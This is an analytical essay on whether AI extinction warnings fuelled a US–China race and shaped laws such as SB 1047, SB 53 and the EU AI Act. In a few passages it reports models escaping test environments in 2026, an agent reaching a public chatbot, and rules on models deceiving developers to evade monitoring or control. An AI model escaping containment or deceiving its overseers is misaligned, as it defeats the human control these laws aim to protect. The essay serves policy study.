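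Nobody has a good estimate of r. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Those playing China tended to prioritize aligned AI and were at least as diligent about safety as those playing the United States. The players portrayed the companies as less responsible than either government. The game can only show how players imagine China, which may differ from what Beijing would do, but it does show that people who think through a race don't always cast China as the reckless side.

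In the game, states that were falling behind often started a conflict to prevent a rival from locking in its dominance, which wrecked even strong safety efforts. The calculation leaves out this danger. When r is 30%, going now looks only two percentage points safer than delaying, so an extra 2% risk of catastrophic war from going now would cancel the advantage. Rendall and colleagues add that governments may misjudge who is ahead, because AI is harder to count than missiles. They also suggest that preventive war may be unlikely, because leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will not fight a nuclear power to stop it.

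### Safety rules as a handicap

Five years before the extinction statement, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of a race narrative, as well as those of an actual race, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and governance, and that the risk of conflict might grow. They accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as China's announcement that it wanted to lead the world in AI, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

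*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines the "Regulation Sacrifice", its term for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws warned Congress that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. OpenAI, advising the government on AI policy, described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri rejects three assumptions that he says must hold for the sacrifice to make sense: that a lead lasts, that rules slow companies down considerably, and that getting ahead without rules makes the country safer.

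Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This is good evidence that leads were short while people did most of the research, but weaker evidence about a future in which AI speeds up AI research, because a small lead might then grow. Abiri also argues that clear rules can encourage innovation by reducing uncertainty. But much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules, and one review he cites found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small. This suggests that regulation does little harm, but it doesn't show that regulation helps. Some AI rules clearly do slow companies down, such as a 60-day wait before a company uses a new model for research.

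Abiri's third objection is the most persuasive. A country that drops its safeguards against AI-assisted biological weapons is more exposed to them no matter who wins the race.

Many of the politicians in Abiri's account show little fear of extinction. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Politicians like Vance accept that AI is enormously important but reject the conclusion that it calls for caution. People who warn of extinction may have helped persuade them of its importance, but ChatGPT and the stock market also contributed.

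Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, blame existential rhetoric more directly. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations use both the supposed race with China and speculative existential risks to replace established safety limits with looser ones of their own. They compare this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. He thought experts should measure risks and society should decide, through its democratic institutions, which were acceptable. The United States kept such limits during an actual nuclear arms race.

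A fixed limit on risk can rule out both options, whereas the race calculation only identifies the less dangerous one. With r at 30%, the government in the example would accept a 16% risk of catastrophe because waiting carries an 18% risk. By comparison, engineers rate safety systems such as emergency shutdowns on a four-level scale. Even the lowest level allows a system to fail at most 10% of the times it is needed, and the highest allows at most 0.01%.

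Khlaaf and Myers West show convincingly that AI companies use terms such as "safety case" more loosely than engineers do. They also describe how a Pentagon task force set up to evaluate AI models chose general tests of capability over traditional safety methods, before a unit for rapid experiments replaced it. But a military that wants new tools quickly has reason to prefer quick tests even without a fear of extinction, and Khlaaf and Myers West do not show that this fear influenced the choice. Fear of extinction can also lead to stricter limits. Huw Price, who takes the risk seriously, wanted to hold AI to the safety record of commercial aviation.

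### A new name in Britain

Khlaaf and Myers West mention Britain's AI Security Institute as another body that relies on capability tests. Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name three days after Vance's speech in Paris. The timing suggests that ministers wanted to move closer to Washington, but doesn't prove it.

The case only partly fits securitisation theory. The technology secretary listed threats to explain the new name, but he asked for no emergency powers. By Floyd's test, the decision not to focus on bias was at most a small securitisation, and only if the government used those threats to justify it. Some later scholars would give it more weight, because they think issues become matters of security through the routine work of agencies as well as dramatic speeches.

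The new name is poor evidence of a race. A government can test models for cyberattacks and fraud without having to build the most powerful model before anyone else. "Security" can mean victory over another state, but it can also mean protection from criminals, which is what the British list was mostly about.

### What the nuclear analogy can teach

People who fear AI and people who want to win the AI race both compare AI with nuclear weapons. The 2023 extinction statement mentions nuclear war, and the American commission wanted a new Manhattan Project. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

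Unlike nuclear weapons, AI has uses across the whole economy, so scholars tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. AI is also harder to inspect, because chips don't give off radiation as uranium does and anyone can copy a model's weights. No AI disaster has been comparable to Hiroshima, so governments have no shared experience of one to draw on.

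Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows what to avoid. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China might see an American safety regime the same way, which is a problem for Aschenbrenner's hope of negotiating from strength. According to a study Hatz reviews, the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and each wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

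The atomic bomb is also the best-known example of fear leading to a race. In 1939 the physicist Leó Szilárd, who had tried to keep research on fission secret, helped to persuade Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The United States built one, and Germany never came close. Szilárd's fear was reasonable given what he knew, but the estimate of Germany's program was wrong, and by the time that was clear the American project was too far along for most of its scientists to want to stop.

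The United States built nuclear weapons first, but its monopoly lasted only four years. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its own bomb in 1949. People who expect superintelligence reply that a four-year lead would be decisive if the leader's AI kept improving itself. Even so, a country that fell behind in nuclear weapons could catch up and defend itself, so the nuclear case gives little support to the belief that second place is worthless.

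Hatz finds that the nuclear analogy also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Between 1944 and 1951, fear of the bomb led governments to seriously consider giving up control of a decisive weapon, an idea that would normally have seemed naive.

### Shared danger as a reason to cooperate

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that racing might be justified if the rival were certain to race. They think such certainty is implausible and that a government can influence its rival through cooperation and deterrence. In the example, when r is 30%, the total risk is 16% if the government goes now and 18% if it delays alone. If the rival agrees to delay too, so that its chance of being first stays at 30%, and the extra time cuts its risk from 30% to 18%, the total falls to 9.6% (0.7 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.18).

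If the rival cheated, the government would face the 18% risk of having delayed alone. But an agreement would still be better than racing if the rival were more than about 24% likely to keep its word (2 ÷ 8.4). A government therefore needs inspections that make cheating unlikely, though not impossible. One study in Hatz's review suggests that inspectors could do this by concentrating on chips.

A government can also reduce the rival's risk without an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think countries should share solutions to alignment for the same reason, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of an AI. If such sharing cut r from 30% to 15%, waiting would become the safer choice in the example, at 10.5% against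 11.5%. But Hatz notes that sharing more complex safety technology requires a lot of trust, because it can reveal sensitive information.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of advanced AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details, and that China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent,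 said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The 2026 talks are evidence that fear of losing control can bring rivals together, since "always under human control" addresses a danger to both countries. The talks have not limited what either country may train, and the warnings may not have caused them. Both governments had other reasons to want a channel for communicating about incidents, including the models that had escaped from American test environments that summer. But a government that cared only about winning would have little reason to help its rival avoid accidents.

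Rivalry and cooperation can also coexist. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, compares AI to EU-Russia relations, in which energy trade continued despite a serious political crisis. Max expects practical cooperation on AI standards and safety alongside secrecy and distrust over military systems. But energy trade did not prevent Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the EU then cut most of its imports of Russian gas. Technical talks between the United States and China could be just as fragile in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

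### The rivalry that was already there

Governments were competing over AI well before hundreds of experts signed the extinction statement. *Killer Apps* (2019), by the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". That same year, China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. By April 2019, more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives, and the US Department of Defense had its own strategy. CNAS was already warning that talk of an arms race could create new dangers.

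Much of this rivalry was economic. Defense One (2018) described AI as important for national competitiveness well beyond the military, and noted that China might use it to speed up growth. The national strategies that Bareis and Katzenbach compared in 2021 also invoked foreign competition. The United States broadly restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release and seven months before the extinction statement.

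The United States has restricted Chinese telecommunications equipment and put a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars, though nobody claims that either could cause human extinction. Economic and military rivalry was therefore enough to produce subsidies, trade restrictions and patriotic speeches about AI, so a critic who blames existential framing for the race has to show what that framing added.

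The belief that only first place counts is the most likely thing the language of survival adds to ordinary rivalry. In an ordinary rivalry, such as over cars or aircraft, a country wants to lead but can still do well in second place. If the first superintelligence would give its owner permanent control of the world, second place is worth almost nothing, and nearly any risk can seem acceptable. The commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI reflects this belief much more than the earlier strategies do, though the commission can only advise. The belief also does not require any fear of extinction, since someone who expects superintelligence to be perfectly obedient has even more reason to want it first.

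The behaviour of both governments suggests that the belief does not yet dominate their policy. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". However, they also cite an October 2025 report that China had begun to talk about superintelligence, and a secret programme would leave few public signs. The US government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, and has even allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Officials who believed that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world would be unlikely to let their main rival buy the chips to build it.

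## Which laws and institutions did the warnings shape?

Politicians have quoted the extinction warnings in speeches and committee papers since 2023, but the word "extinction" seldom appears in the agreements and laws that followed. For instance, California's 2025 law on catastrophic risks from AI concerns incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Showing that the warnings caused a particular measure is much harder than tracing how the wording changed, because the popularity of ChatGPT, industrial policy and rivalry with China were also pushing governments in the same direction.

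### From Brussels to Bletchley

On 13 September 2023, the president of the European Commission read the whole extinction statement to the European Parliament. In *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, von der Leyen (2023) said AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected, leaving "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it. She used the warning to press for quick adoption of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and to propose a global panel on AI like the IPCC, which assesses climate science for governments. She also announced that AI start-ups could train their models on Europe's supercomputers.

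The Commission had already proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so the warning cannot be why the Act existed. The offer of supercomputers also suggests that von der Leyen did not take the warning as a reason to slow AI down.

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced an international summit on AI safety on 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It does not mention extinction, AGI or superintelligence, and it includes fairness, privacy and bias among the issues it calls "critically important".

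The declaration's urgency is mainly about research to better understand the risks. It leaves each country to regulate in its own way. Sunak praised the signatories for agreeing on "the urgency behind understanding the risks of AI", according to the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade.

Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own the same week. *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists three core functions for the British institute: testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research and sharing information. The testing was to include ways of finding bias in training data. The institute had no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

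Britain might have built a similar institute without the extinction statement. Five weeks before the statement appeared, the government promised £100 million for a taskforce on the kind of model behind ChatGPT, partly to help British industry. That taskforce became the institute. But the pause letter had come out a month before the government's promise and had already reached legislators. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act wrote that they shared some of the letter's concerns, though not its more alarming claims, and called for a world summit on AI.

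In May 2023 the G7 countries began the Hiroshima process, a series of talks on generative AI whose agenda included copyright and disinformation. These talks give some idea of what governments would have discussed without the warnings. Governments probably wanted international talks more because of ChatGPT than because they feared extinction. The warnings better explain why the Bletchley summit concentrated on the most advanced models.

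The warnings seem to have done little harm here to the choice of instrument or the pace. A testing body costs little, and a later government can redirect it, as the British government did in 2025. No one skipped a parliamentary debate to hold a summit. The stronger complaint is about who took part. More than 100 organisations, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, told Sunak in an open letter that the summit had marginalised workers and the communities most affected by AI, while AI companies had a prominent place. The institute then relied on those companies to let it test their models, because no law required them to.

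### California's two bills

The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, and its advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), reproduces that statement and much of the pause letter. It opens with a letter in which current and former AI company employees mention possible human extinction, and it calls the bill "a strong framework for effective oversight" in response to that danger.

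The bill's own findings were more restrained, mentioning weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks but not extinction (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies). Bareis and colleagues criticize the bill for an alarmist story about models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", but those words come from the committee's analysis.

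The words were also accurate. SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power to train. The most advanced models of mid-2024 had used about a tenth as many operations. Developers of larger models would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut their models down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or comparable harm.

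Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, the date given in his veto message and confirmed by the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Bareis and colleagues date the veto to August, when the legislature passed the bill.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. But he opposed singling out models by size and cost, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted a policy based on "empirical evidence and science", and a group of academics and other experts wrote a report over the following months on what it should contain.

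Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's replacement bill, SB 53. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of the Governor of California presents the law as a response to the experts' recommendations.

Yet SB 53 keeps the features that Newsom had criticised. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies regardless of whether a hospital or a games company uses the model. But SB 53 requires less than the earlier bill, with no compulsory audit, no shutdown rule and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. The largest companies mainly have to publish their own safety plans and follow them. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener described the bill as writing into law the voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already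 made.

Reactions to the two bills fit this reading. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, welcomed the veto of SB 1047 and said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation". The Hill reported that several prominent California Democrats in Congress had also voiced concerns about the bill, whereas Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The burden on companies therefore explains the veto better than the threshold does.

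Existential framing helped get a demanding bill through the legislature, but Newsom rejected it. The framing may even have made the bill easier to reject, since he contrasted it with other bills he had just signed on "specific, known risks". If the evidence did not support one of his two decisions, it could well have been the milder one. In late 2026 Microsoft was asking for compulsory tests before release and Dario Amodei was asking for audits, so the requirements California dropped no longer look excessive.

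California has since provided for outside assessments of AI systems, but developers can decline them. When Newsom signed the law, SB 813, its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, said that the most powerful AI systems "pose real threats to humanity" when teamed with AI agents, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. His warning accompanied a mild measure rather than the extreme kind that critics worry frightening language leads to.

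### Europe's rules for general-purpose AI

The European Commission organised its 2021 draft of the AI Act around uses of AI such as hiring, credit and policing, with no special rules for general-purpose models. The political scientist Onur Bakiner later analysed 302 responses to the draft and found, according to *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), that different groups described the problems with AI in distinct and often conflicting ways. They also disagreed with lawmakers about how AI's characteristics should affect regulation and what form legal oversight should take. Europe's dispute over what to regulate therefore began before ChatGPT and the 2023 warnings.

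The rules for general-purpose models came later. Committees of the European Parliament approved a version in May 2023, after the pause letter but before the extinction statement. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the rules with self-regulation, partly to protect European developers. Negotiators still agreed on the final Act in December, five weeks after the Bletchley summit.

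The final Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Recital 110, which explains the term, refers to "international approaches" that have drawn attention to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Bletchley Declaration contains the same phrase about control, which makes this an unusually clear trace of the warnings in a law. But the recital only explains the rules, and it also covers bias, disinformation and privacy. ChatGPT remains the simplest reason for these rules, because a law organised by use had no obvious place for a model with thousands of uses.

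The EU's voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, tells companies how they can comply with the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both 2023 statements, chaired one of the groups that drafted it. *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026) describes what the code's safety chapter requires of signatories. They must keep a safety framework up to date, decide in advance how much systemic risk is acceptable, and release a model only if it stays within that limit. They must also write a report on each model and make named executives responsible for its risks. The EU's AI Office oversees this process.

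Every signatory has to examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An earlier draft also included large-scale illegal discrimination. Companies may still have to consider it, but it is no longer a risk every signatory must examine. Of all the changes in these four cases, this one looks most like existential concerns displacing a present harm.

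Oleart and Flores Moleón instead attribute such changes to the influence of large technology companies, which spend more on lobbying in Brussels than any other sector, and to a habit of treating political questions as technical ones. In a close reading, they compared the AI Act, the code and a set of ethics guidelines that EU experts wrote in 2019 on eight points, including who is responsible for AI and which risks matter. The 2019 guidelines gave weight to social and environmental well-being, while the code concentrates on technical risks that companies can measure and document.

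Their comparison of three documents shows that the EU's priorities narrowed, but it cannot separate the influence of lobbyists from that of people who feared extinction. Both groups could have pushed for the same change, since a company may prefer testing a model for dangerous knowledge of biology to accounting for the model's effects on society. But the companies did not get everything they wanted, and Meta refused to sign the code.

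The timetable may be another drawback of the warnings. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before most of the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those high-risk rules. Postponing them hurts job applicants whom biased software might reject, but the Commission cited a lack of technical standards and the burden on business, which have little to do with extinction.

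The warnings probably made the EU's code somewhat narrower and gave technical experts more say in it. They had little effect on the rest of the AI Act, which is still mostly about ordinary uses of AI.

### What the texts require

The table compares SB 1047, SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example from weapons or cyberattacks | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Serious effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
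| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | Presumed to include those over 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, ability to shut down, yearly outside audit | Published safety framework, published summaries of risk assessments | Model evaluation, reduction of systemic risks, cybersecurity |
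| Power to stop a release | Ban if the risk is unreasonable | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Reporting of incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Without undue delay |

A person could support any of these texts without believing that AI could end humanity. Many airliner crashes kill more than fifty people, and an ordinary safety regulator would want to know about a product that could kill that many. A legislator who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could have voted for SB 53 solely out of concern about cyberattacks.

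Some of the details still reflect the original fear. SB 53 lists "evading the control" of the developer or user among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. Companies must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. This rule would be obvious to somebody who has read about AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals, but a lawyer thinking only about faulty products would be unlikely to propose it.

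Legislators narrowed other parts of that idea. One amendment to the later bill, listed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, limits certain kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm. Under the final law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The OpenAI agent that reached a public chatbot in September 2026 would not have counted unless it had injured somebody. If reporting is meant to give early warning of a catastrophe, this requirement excludes some of the most useful cases.

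The thresholds matter as much as the list of harms. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU's presumption but below California's limit, however dangerous it is. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed limit gradually stops covering models as capable as those it once covered. This was Newsom's best objection to SB 1047, and it applies equally to SB 53, the law he signed. To address this, SB 53 has California's Department of Technology recommend new definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would still have to adopt them.

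SB 53's definition of catastrophe also excludes many harms, such as a chatbot encouraging one teenager to commit suicide or hiring software rejecting thousands of applicants because of their race. People who suffer these harms depend on other laws, so it matters whether legislators were still passing them.

### Laws on everything else

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's main bill on catastrophic AI risks in 2024, he wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on known AI risks in the previous 30 days. The subjects before the legislature that year included deepfakes, online privacy and workforce disruption.

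The balance was similar in 2025. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts SB 53 among more than a dozen new AI laws. Another sets safety rules for companion chatbots, including protections for children.

The pattern holds across the country. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted around 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted or enacted in 2025. Only California and New York passed laws aimed mainly at catastrophic risks that year. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes that some states were considering bills like SB 53, while others were focusing on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. The best-known federal AI measure to become law in 2025 was the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent.

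These counts are fairly strong evidence that catastrophic-risk laws did not replace the others, but weaker evidence that the warnings had no downside. A law that sets up a study group counts as much as one that lets victims sue, and legislators might have passed 120 measures instead of 100 if SB 53 had not taken up some of their time. But even if SB 53 took as much work as ten ordinary bills, it would account for only a small part of state legislatures' work on AI.

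Some laws on present harms met resistance. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, then postponed it in 2025 after companies complained about the cost. As with the EU's high-risk rules, the pressure came from people who wanted less regulation of any kind. Business lobbyists may have been a greater threat to such laws than people worried about extinction were.

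### Washington in the autumn of 2026

Presidents have made most American federal policy on advanced AI, which makes it easy to reverse. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Oldenburg and Papyshev point out that Trump's replacement order describes AI as a contest in which the United States must "act decisively to retain global leadership".

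When Jacob Coxon issued his warning on 8 September 2026, the Trump administration already distrusted AI regulation. Six days later Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He met the heads of several AI companies on 29 September. On 4 October he set up a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

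Trump's tone kept changing. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

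In the twenty days between the "hoax" remark and the task force, the president began using the language of the people he had dismissed, but policy changed much less. None of these announcements required AI companies to do anything. Biden's order, which came about without a viral resignation, had at least required reports.

Coxon's warning is only one possible reason for the change of tone. That summer, two American companies had admitted that their models had escaped from test environments. The midterm elections were approaching, and polls showed strong support for safety standards. The company leaders who met Trump may also have persuaded him in private. The government had treated advanced models as a security matter since at least June, when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of them.

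The most likely harm in this case comes from who makes the decisions. The director of national intelligence oversees agencies that work largely in secret and focus mainly on foreign threats. They are well placed to find out whether another country has stolen a model, but not to judge what a safety test should cost or whom an accident would hurt. A civilian regulator would normally publish its proposals and invite comments. If the task force makes most of the decisions instead, outsiders will have trouble judging whether they were good.

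Attention clearly increased, and forming a task force in less than four weeks is quick for a government. It is less clear that the warnings led to a worse policy instrument, because there was hardly any instrument to judge for most of the autumn. Anyone who thinks the evidence supported compulsory testing will say that the government did too little. The extinction framing may be partly to blame, because it gave Trump an easy target. A documented escape from a test environment would be harder for a president to call a hoax than a prediction about the end of the decade. But Trump also opposed robust regulation long after he stopped using the word "hoax", so he would probably have resisted new rules however critics had described the danger.

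### Three manifestos and what governments did

Trump's opposition to regulation has its own story about the future, in which technology will bring prosperity if governments stay out of the way. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare this story with two others and argue that each of them narrows the range of policies that governments consider. They chose one text for each:

- *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found;
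- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by Marc Andreessen;
- *Research Philosophy* (2022), by DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute.

Oldenburg and Papyshev asked what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, what role science plays and how much people can still change. MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity and wants countries to agree on an "off switch" for its development. Andreessen thinks more technology can solve any material problem and treats regulation as an obstacle. DAIR wants technology to serve marginalised communities, and thinks those communities should help plan research and be able to refuse harmful systems altogether.

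Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three present the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy each proposes. A government that fully accepted MIRI's account would see little reason to work on complaints procedures, because it would believe that only a halt could save anyone, and one that accepted Andreessen's would see no reason for audits.

The charge of determinism is less convincing against DAIR. Oldenburg and Papyshev make it because DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless people resist. But most warnings are conditional in this way, such as a warning that a river will flood unless somebody repairs the bank. A warning narrows policy when it rules out other remedies, and DAIR's demand that communities have a say leaves open what they will choose.

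One text from each group shows what a prominent advocate wanted, not what the whole group wanted or what governments did. Oldenburg and Papyshev also look briefly at policy in several countries and find similar assumptions in it. For example, they think Biden's threshold wrongly treated the amount of computing as a measure of danger. But they acknowledge that they do not explain how such ideas reach policymakers, through lobbying, the media or some other route. A government could have chosen a computing threshold simply because computing is easier to measure than danger.

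In the four cases, no government adopted any of the manifestos in full. The closest provision to MIRI's off switch was the shutdown rule in SB 1047, which would have applied only to a company's own models. Newsom vetoed the bill. Trump's opposition to regulation is close to Andreessen's, but a believer in free markets would not normally recommend closing models to foreigners. The EU kept rules against discrimination alongside its new rules on loss of control. Legislators had to find majorities and companies lobbied them, so most of what survived was a compromise that none of the three authors would have written.

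Oldenburg and Papyshev would prefer governments to collect evidence of what AI does, try out rules on a small scale and revise them often. They also want better ways for people to complain and get compensation after something goes wrong. SB 53 takes a small step towards collecting such evidence. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of reported incidents every year, which will give legislators evidence to consider as well as forecasts.

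This approach works best for failures that leave time to learn from them. Oldenburg and Papyshev give the example of nuclear power, where American regulators revised their safety rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They concede that the comparison may fail for AI, because people who fear an AI takeover do not expect a second chance. But they argue that most AI failures so far have been visible and gradual, so society can improve its oversight before the stakes become extreme. SB 53 will provide evidence on that argument only if companies report near misses, and the law does not require them to report an escape in which nobody is hurt.
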